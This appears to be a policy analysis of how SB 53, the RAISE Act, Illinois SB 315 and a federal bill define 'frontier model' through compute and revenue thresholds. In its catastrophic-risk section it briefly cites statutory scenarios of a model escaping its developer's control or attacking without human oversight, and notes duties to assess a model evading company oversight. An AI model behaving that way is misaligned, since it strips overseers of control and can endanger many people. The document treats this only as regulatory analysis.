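An early version of SB 1047 defined covered models using both a rule and a standard. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis from before the Senate vote, a model was covered if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations (the rule) or if developers could reasonably expect it to have "similar performance capabilities" on commonly used benchmark tests (the standard).

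The performance clause would have kept the definition current as training methods improved, since a later model could match one trained with 10^26 operations while using far less computation. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was well below the threshold but could still have qualified on performance.

However, the clause would have been hard to apply. Nobody was yet known to have built a 10^26 model, so developers would have had to compare their plans with a hypothetical one. Many of the duties also began before training, so developers would have had to make the comparison without benchmark results.

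The early bill also let a developer avoid most of the duties by determining before training that its model would not have hazardous capabilities. This exemption was first called a "positive safety determination" and later a "limited duty exemption". It resembled the EU procedure in which a provider argues that its model presents no systemic risk, except that in California the developer made the decision itself. In June 2024 the Assembly committee proposed amendments that eliminated the exemption, according to *SB 1047*, its analysis of the bill.

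By 3 July 2024, SB 1047 had also dropped the performance clause and added a cost test to the compute threshold. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024) quotes the new definition, under which a model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers were to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, according to the law firm Orrick (2024), so a company that owned its chips would have used the same prices as one that rented them.

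Start-up founders and open-source AI advocates were among the bill's loudest critics that spring, and Wiener offered the cost test to assure them that the bill would not cover them. The legal blog Inside Global Tech likewise describes the test as meant to exclude models from small companies. Dropping the performance clause helped the same critics, because a small developer with an unusually efficient model was the most likely to meet that clause unexpectedly.

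At first the cost test made little difference, because Foley & Lardner put the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million, or about 10^18 operations per dollar. But computing gets cheaper. If a dollar bought twice as many operations, a run of 10^26 would cost $50 million, and a developer would have to reach 2 × 10^26 before the bill applied. The cost test would therefore have raised the amount of computation that brought a model into the category as hardware improved, whereas the early clause would have lowered it as training methods improved.

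The final version of SB 1047 had a separate test for fine-tuned models. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. Wiener added the $10 million condition in August 2024 to protect start-ups that adapt open models. If the fine-tuning didn't meet both conditions, the company had no duties, and the result counted as a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer still had to take precautions.

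For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in this test, 3 × 10^25 operations, is close to the EU's later limit of a third of the original compute, or about 3.3 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the EU limit rises to about 3.3 × 10^26, while California's would have stayed at 3 × 10^25.

SB 1047's definition applied to any artificial intelligence model above the thresholds, whether or not it was general-purpose, so a weather model of sufficient size and cost would have qualified. The bill also defined a developer as a "person", a term that included companies, individuals and other nongovernmental organisations, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). A government laboratory could therefore have trained the same model without becoming a developer.

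LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) records amendments as late as 22 August, a week before the final votes. By then the definition no longer included the early version's two judgements about capability, one that could cover a smaller model and one that could exempt a larger model. It used only quantities that a developer could estimate before training.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes, Newsom objected that by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models, SB 1047 could give people "a false sense of security" about a fast-changing technology. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so.

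Newsom also complained that SB 1047 did not take into account how people used a model. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument during the EU negotiations of 2023. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe to act, but he wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

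Wiener replied on the day of the veto that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, saying that leading AI researchers had helped write it, and warned that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

Wiener was right that the objections led to different remedies. Addressing the danger of small models would mean covering more of them, including those made by the start-ups that the cost test was there to protect, while regulating according to use would mean relieving large models that do harmless work. But his reply did not show that computation is a good sign of danger. The committee made a better case for it in 2025, when it observed that progress in AI had come mostly from larger training runs, so the most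 advanced models at any given time are generally those trained with the most computation. This supports using computation to identify the most advanced models, but a less advanced model could still be dangerous, which was Newsom's concern.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts. In its June 2025 report, the group concluded that training compute should serve at most as a first filter for deciding which developers deserved closer attention. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53.

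### SB 53 in July 2025: defining the company first

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Amendments on 8 July added duties to publish safety information and report incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, sets out the amended bill's definitions, which do not include "frontier model".

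The July version instead defined a type of company. A "large developer" was anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer's duties covered its foundation models in general, including those far below the threshold. To leave some of them out of its safety protocol, the company had to explain how it had concluded that they posed no material catastrophic risk.

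The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to both features in a letter to the committee. They said that the bill did not define "frontier" and in effect treated every foundation model as a frontier model, and that developers should not have to justify each exclusion. They also wanted the bill to apply according to a model's risk rather than its developer's size. The Chamber of Progress, another industry association, criticized a $100 million threshold for computing cost, although the 8 July text did not contain one.

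At the July hearing Wiener agreed that a company would also need more than $100 million in annual revenue to count as a large developer. The committee cited the working group's doubts about relying on compute alone and a wish to spare small start-ups. It took the figure from a proposal that the AI company Anthropic had published nine days earlier. SB 1047 had also used a $100 million threshold, but it applied to the cost of training a model rather than to the company's revenue.

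The same amendments specified that the compute total included later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. They kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but removed a legislative finding that it "captures the current frontier of foundation model development".

### What changed by September

Amendments of 5 September gave the bill almost its final form. In its September analysis, the committee described them as narrowing the bill "to address opposition concerns". The official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show "large developer" becoming "frontier developer" or "large frontier developer", and many references to foundation models becoming references to frontier models.

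The change from "foundation" to "frontier" removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the mandatory duties, regardless of who had made them. A company that had trained one very large model no longer had to account for its small ones or explain why they were safe enough to ignore. The only remaining provision on smaller foundation models encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving them.

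Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, but created a lower tier with lighter duties for developers that pass the compute threshold and not the revenue threshold. The effect on a company therefore depended on its revenue, as the following table shows for a company that has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Revenue in the preceding year | Text of 8 July | After the July hearing | Enacted law |
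|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Basic duties |
| $800 million | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

"Full duties" here means the heaviest set of duties in each version, and these also became lighter over the summer. The September amendments reduced the middle company's obligations. But the smallest company, which was entirely exempt after the July hearing, acquired some obligations, so the committee's word "narrowing" fits the bill as a whole but not its effect on every developer.

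The trade groups still objected. They wrote that SB 53 now covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue, and they repeated that small companies could build risky models. Their description overlooked the bill's lower tier. Anthropic supported the bill and defended the revenue threshold, arguing that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens. The legislature kept computation as the test for a frontier model.

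### The enacted definitions

The law builds its terms one inside another, starting with the foundation model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, gives three conditions for this term, and a model must meet all of them:

- "Trained on a broad data set"
- "Designed for generality of output"
- "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks"

SB 53's wording is close to the European Parliament's 2023 proposal and just as open-ended. The change from SB 1047 matters little for chatbots, but it excludes a very large weather model that SB 1047 would have covered.

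SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by using hardware that works with whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers. SB 53 drops SB 1047's cost test, so the threshold does not rise as computing gets cheaper.

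The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the combined 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. Without this provision, a developer could have stayed below the threshold by moving more of its training into the later stages. The law does not mention computation used to generate synthetic data. The European Commission counts this computation if the data are private, so a developer may have to calculate different totals for the same model in California and the EU.

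Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. Intention matters because a model at the start of training has used almost no computation and is not yet a frontier model. A company that starts a run in March and plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer in March, even if the run takes weeks to pass 10^26 and the company releases the model in the autumn. The law has no specific rule for a company that abandons such a run halfway.

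The same requirement also applies when one company modifies another's model. If one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 more, the total exceeds 10^26, so the modified model arguably counts as a frontier model. But neither company has itself used enough computation to be a frontier developer, so on a literal reading nobody owes any duties for the model. SB 1047 would not have covered it either, because its fine-tuning test applied only to models that started as covered models. SB 53 has no separate fine-tuning test, so a company that modifies another's model becomes a frontier developer only when its own computation passes the full threshold.

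A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a large corporation cannot qualify for the lower tier by putting its AI research in a subsidiary with no sales. Because the test measures revenue rather than wealth, a new company that has raised billions from investors but has hardly any customers belongs to the lower tier. It may move up the January after its sales rise sharply.

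Both of the committee's analyses of the bill use "frontier" more loosely than the statute does. They describe frontier models as "also known as 'general purpose AI'", a term that covers a much larger class in EU law. Their examples of frontier models include R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 was built on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the formula given earlier. That is about a thirtieth of the statutory threshold, and the reinforcement learning that followed was too small to close the gap. R1 is therefore a frontier model in the background section but falls outside the definition the committee recommended in the same document. This fits the local-meaning hypothesis, although documents written before a law takes effect cannot show how people will use the word once they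 are used to the law.

### Duties in the two tiers

SB 53 attaches duties to developers, and most of the demanding ones apply only to the large.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes: basic facts such as intended uses, languages and restrictions | Yes: also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
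| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes: also none about compliance with its own framework |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns | No | Yes |

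A frontier AI framework is a set of documented procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law lists the subjects the framework must address, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, and lets the developer decide how to address them. Any frontier developer must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

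A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer under California law even if only its own researchers use the model, so California largely avoids the EU Act's difficulty with models that never reach the market. A large developer's framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. The basic report is due only when the developer makes the model available to others. Unlike the EU, California does not require developers to notify the state that they have passed the compute threshold.

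Newsom thus signed a law with the same compute threshold as the bill he had vetoed, and it covers no more of the small, specialised models he had worried about. The duties changed most. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that the new law dropped the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the compulsory audits, and capped penalties at $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. A poorly placed threshold does less damage if it leads to an unnecessary report than if it leads to a ban on release. This may explain why a definition that was unacceptable in 2024 was acceptable a year later, though the working group's report also gave Newsom a study to cite, which may have been reason enough for him.

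### Catastrophic risk

The danger that justified the law appears in the definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

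- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both a certain scale of harm and certain kinds of conduct, though the Future of Privacy Forum presents them as alternatives. A model that steals $10 million on its own initiative does not cause enough harm to qualify, and giving thousands of people bad medical advice is not a kind of conduct the statute covers. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

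In July the conduct was in a separate definition, of "dangerous capability". In September the drafters moved it into the definition of "catastrophic risk" and narrowed the cyberattack provision. The July list included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and the trade groups had objected that existing software could already assist in one. The enacted version counts only attacks without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a frontier model to write the code for an attack on a hospital network but directed the attack personally, the incident would have fitted the July wording, given enough deaths, but would not fit the enacted law's cyberattack provision.

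The drafters also removed the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which the trade groups had said contradicted "single incident", so a series of smaller harms that together pass 50 deaths no longer counts. The text of 8 July had required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the July hearing widened the definition by lowering that number to 50.

Under SB 53, catastrophic risk determines what a large developer must assess and describe in its framework, which incidents developers must report, and what they must not lie about. It does not affect whether a model is a frontier model. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is covered even if every test shows it to be harmless. Under section 22757.12, large developers set their own thresholds for deciding whether a model that is already covered has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

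The definition of catastrophic risk also refers to frontier models. If a model trained with 10^25 operations could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it would therefore pose no "catastrophic risk" in the statutory sense, however many people the weapon might kill. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledges that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that additional legislation may then be necessary.

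## How did New York define a frontier model, and why did other American bills adopt the same number?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the New York bill covered smaller models that a developer distils from a very large one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced its definitions with California's. Illinois enacted nearly the same definitions in July 2026, and bills in Utah and in Congress used the same figure of 10^26 operations.

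### The version signed in December 2025

Under the text that Hochul signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model was either of the following:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million;
- a model that someone produced by distilling a model of the first kind, at a compute cost above $5 million.

The act limited distillation to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of correct answers, in this case the larger model's. A developer that used the larger model only to score the smaller one's attempts could have argued that this was reinforcement learning and so outside the clause. The clause also didn't cover a model distilled from an already distilled one, because the model being distilled had to qualify as a frontier model through its own computation and cost.

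The bill defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run at average American cloud prices when training began, much as SB 1047 had. The commentary *RTFB* expected the $100 million condition to decide most cases and to limit the law to a handful of companies. The state Senate's first print of the bill, from March 2025, put the $5 million condition in the definition of a large developer. The final version moved that condition, which then exempted cheap distilled models, even those of a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on other models.

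Only a "large developer" had duties, meaning someone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for frontier models. A large developer needed a written safety protocol before deploying a frontier model. It could not deploy one if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Deployment included most of a company's own use of its model, but not training or evaluation.

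### The amendment of March 2026

New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. Lawmakers introduced the RAISE Act's amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole 2025 article. The new article drops the cost test and the distillation clause, and takes its definitions of a foundation model, a frontier model and a large frontier developer from SB 53, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

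Some of these changes widened the law. The 2025 version applied only to someone who had trained a frontier model, while the amended act also applies to someone who has started training one. If computing became cheap enough for a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations to cost $90 million, the amended act would cover the resulting model, but the 2025 version would not have. Developers with low revenue also now have some duties, regardless of how much they have spent.

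Other changes narrowed it. A very large model with a single purpose, such as weather forecasting, no longer qualifies. "Deploy" now means making a model available to a third party. Large developers must still manage the risks of internal use and send the state a summary of their assessments, normally every three months.

The duties became lighter too. The amended act no longer prohibits releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) traces the framework requirements and the definition of catastrophic risk to SB 53. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and added a register of large frontier developers. The act never defines the term "large frontier model", which appears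 in one penalty clause and is probably a drafting error from combining two texts.

Accounts of the law differ because Hochul signed the old text while announcing the new one. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the cost and distillation tests. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the $500 million revenue test, which had been agreed but was not yet in the statute. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says the law takes effect on 1 July 2027, but the amendment sets the date at 1 January 2027. The 2025 text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026 if counted from the signing. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later, so the distillation clause may have been in force for about a week.

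### One distilled model under each law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $300 million to train a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It then spends $8 million and uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a smaller model on the large one's answers until the two have similar capabilities. The smaller model's own training compute is 8 percent of the threshold.

| Model | RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | Amended RAISE Act and SB 53 |
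|---|---|---|
| The large model | Frontier model | Frontier model |
| The smaller model, if the same company distils it | Frontier model, with all the duties of a large developer | Not a frontier model |
| The smaller model, if a start-up with no other models distils it | Frontier model, but the start-up has no duties | Not a frontier model |

Under the 2025 version, the company would have needed a safety protocol and appropriate safeguards before releasing the smaller model. Under the amended act and SB 53, it is still a large frontier developer because it trained the large model, but it must publish a report only when it releases a frontier model. If it keeps the large model for its own staff and sells only the smaller one, it never has to publish that report, though it must still assess the risks of using the large model internally.

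The 2025 clause did not require a company to distil its own model, so the start-up's model would have been a frontier model. But the start-up had spent $8 million on frontier models, far below the $100 million threshold for a large developer. It would have had to distil 13 such models, for $104 million, before it had any duties. The amendment therefore did little to reduce coverage of small companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies that only use or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the new text. The amendment did end coverage of the smaller models that the largest developers distil.

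The amended act might still cover some of those smaller models. The compute total includes computing power used for "other material modifications" that a developer applies to a preceding foundation model. If the company made its smaller model by removing parts of the large one and retraining the rest, a regulator could call the result a modification and count the original 3 × 10^26 operations. That argument is much weaker for a new model trained only on the large model's answers.

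### Why New York gave up its own definition

According to JD Supra, Hochul said the agreed changes were meant to bring New York's approach further into line with California's SB 53. That aim alone would explain the loss of the distillation clause, since SB 53 has no equivalent, but someone in the negotiations may also have objected to the clause itself.

The final law differed from the one its sponsors, led by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, had written. Andrews attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* calls the outcome a compromise in which California's language replaced much of the text but several important original provisions survived. The 72-hour deadline is one of them. New York conformed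 to California on which models the law covers.

Companies had an obvious interest in this, because a developer that sells a model across the country would rather calculate one compute total than keep separate records of cloud prices and distillation for New York. CCIA, a trade group of technology companies, estimated that replacing state AI laws with a national one would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. As Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out, the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is almost no guide to the cost of a second definition of "frontier model".

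The third pressure came from Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but on 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". On 20 March 2026, a week before Hochul signed the amendment, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

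These dates fit the view that New York copied California's definitions to reduce the risk of conflict with the administration, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Hochul had enough reason to follow California without the threat. If that was the aim, copying the definitions was at best a partial remedy. Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at Wiley, conclude that the final act is in tension with federal policy and that its other provisions still create "another unique state standard."

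### Illinois and Utah

Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act also uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says it was modeled on SB 53.

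Illinois borrowed its definition but was the first state to require large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using the same regulatory template. This suggests that borrowing a definition lets legislators add a new duty without reopening the argument over who should bear it.

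Some of the bill's supporters still used looser descriptions than its precise definition. A page from its sponsor, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, describes large frontier developers as companies that develop advanced models "such as ChatGPT and Claude". These are product names, and each product has run on many models of different sizes. A model's brand does not determine whether the law applies to it.

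In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed HB 286, which used the same compute threshold and placed the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. These developers would have had to publish a public safety plan and, unlike under the other states' laws, a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill used the threshold to pick out large companies, but the risk that a chatbot harms a child has no clear connection with 10^26 operations. A company whose popular companion chatbot ran on a smaller model, or on someone else's, would not have needed a plan.

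HB 286's familiar definition evidently did not protect it from federal opposition. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. On 12 February 2026 the White House had written to the Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

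### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal began as a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) identifies its lead authors as Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Preemption means federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. On 23 July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act.

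Its definition of a frontier model, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is almost identical to those of the three states. The tests for companies are new:

| Text | Model it covers | Company test for the heavier duties | Position on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Foundation model above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year | Enacted |
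| Amended RAISE Act | The same | The same | Enacted, effective January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | Enacted, effective January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | Model above 10^26 operations | Revenue of at least $500 million a year | Failed |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Foundation model above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months; a further tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | In committee |

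A young company that has trained a frontier model, earned $60 million in three years and spent $3 billion on AI would have only the basic duties in the three states, but would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill. An established software company that has also trained a frontier model, but earns $800 million a year and has spent $300 million on AI over three years, would be a large frontier developer in the three states and not under the federal bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, defends the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators.

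A small change of wording also altered the compute count. The states include computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The federal bill changes the last phrase to "other substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a company deploys a frontier model, such as adding a feature or releasing its parameters. Such a change may require no training computation. The definition is also circular, because it applies to frontier models and the count is meant to determine whether a model is one. The bill lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately, so the result would be the same in most cases.

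The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute threshold by regulation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical commentary, objects that the official could not lower it. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the bill's own criteria, under which the official is to match the threshold to the models that present catastrophic risk and account for more efficient training methods. If better methods allowed a dangerous model to be trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, those criteria would call for a lower threshold.

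The July text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan released an outline that would turn this clause into "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws survive. She has not released the full text, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

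The outline matters for the definitions as well as the duties. Under a federal floor, the states could keep their revenue threshold alongside the federal spending test, and companies would have to apply both. New York might also be free to restore its distillation clause, depending on whether the full text treats covering more models as more protective.

### Agreement or convenience

The spread of 10^26 makes the definition look settled at first. Three states have enacted that threshold in nearly the same words, and members of both parties in Congress have proposed it. The local-meaning hypothesis allows for jurisdictions that define the same term precisely but differently, which these American laws have not done.

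Each legislature copied the number from a predecessor, so their agreement is weaker evidence for it than independent judgements would be. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110, which, as described earlier, was provisional until officials set a better one. California's legislators even deleted a finding that the number captured the current frontier, but kept the number.

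Another federal bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define an "advanced artificial intelligence system" rather than a frontier model, and it requires Congress to approve any new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Some proposals to regulate the largest developers use a measure other than computation. The framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October 2026 would require AI companies to obtain a public charter and would sort them by whether they are worth $1 billion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), it leaves "AI company" undefined.

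Companies have also helped spread the common language. Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill that, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), borrows from California's legislation and would override some state laws. Under the framework behind the draft, the rules apply to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. This combines the states' figure with a spending test like the one in Congress, so the choice between versions would matter to a developer close to either threshold.

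The best evidence of why legislators adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations comes from New York, the one state that had passed a different definition and then had to choose between its own and California's. Its legislature had decided that a distilled model could be a frontier model at a small fraction of that computation. It gave up that position in a negotiation about matching California, and the governor's stated reason for the change was consistency with California, not a new view of which models are dangerous. Legislators may well also agree that models above 10^26 operations deserve attention.

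## What did the precise definitions gain?

Legislators copied the number from one another, but it may still be a good choice. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued that training compute was the most suitable measure available for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention, provided that the law used it only as a first filter.

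### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's argument starts from scaling laws. Researchers have observed that as developers use more compute, a model's loss (its error in predicting data) falls fairly predictably. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them, and more people rely on them. These relationships are all approximate, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

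Training compute is preferred to better proxies because it can be estimated before training starts and is hard to manipulate. A company that needs tens of thousands of chips for a training run has to estimate its compute anyway to plan the budget. A developer might lower its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable, but with a given training method it cannot cut compute substantially without weakening the model.

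Outsiders can in principle check the figure too. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's model or data. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take 25,000 of these chips 21 weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach full speed. A customer could hardly hide a run that large from the company.

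Finally, training with more compute costs more, so a high threshold spares developers with little money. Heim and Koessler estimate that the main training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding staff and experiments. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of the larger run to about $35 million by late 2026.

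Because compute is a crude measure, they would use it to trigger only light or reversible duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The test results would then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They accept some precautions based on compute alone, if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. The EU's upper tier roughly follows this design, since a provider can argue that its model presents no systemic risk. SB 1047 moved away from it when legislators removed the exemption for harmless models but kept heavy duties. SB 53 has no exemption either, but a developer with a harmless model mostly has to publish documents about it.

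### When a rule is cheaper than a standard

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared how much work rules and standards require. A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers have to decide its content in advance, while a standard leaves more work to everyone who wants to obey it and every official who enforces it, since they have to figure out what it requires in each case. Rules therefore make more sense when people will apply the law often, and standards when the situation is rare.

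A compute threshold saves work mostly for companies that the laws do not regulate, because developers have to apply a definition even to learn that it excludes them. A start-up with a modest language model can check a compute threshold with one multiplication, whereas "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" might require a lawyer and a series of tests. The small number of frontier models favours a standard only if these other developers are ignored, since a regulator could examine each frontier model individually.

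The other half of Kaplow's comparison, that rules take more work to write than standards, fits less well. Writing this rule should have taken a lot of work, since someone had to find the amount of compute at which models become worrying. Legislators in several states skipped that work by borrowing 10^26 from an executive order, where it was meant as a stopgap. As a result, they wrote the rule about as easily as a standard, but without the inquiry that would have shown whether the number was right.

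In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely, and make the requirements more specific over time. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. This recommendation concerns what developers must do, so it is compatible with a precise definition of which developers must do it.

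Schuett and colleagues make several assumptions that hold for rules about how developers must behave, but not for rules about which developers are covered. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and safety practices still immature, so a legislature that prescribed particular tests in 2025 would probably have chosen some of them badly. They also assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. That is reasonable for a company with a large legal department, but uncertainty about who is covered also affects smaller companies, including many that the legislature never meant to regulate.

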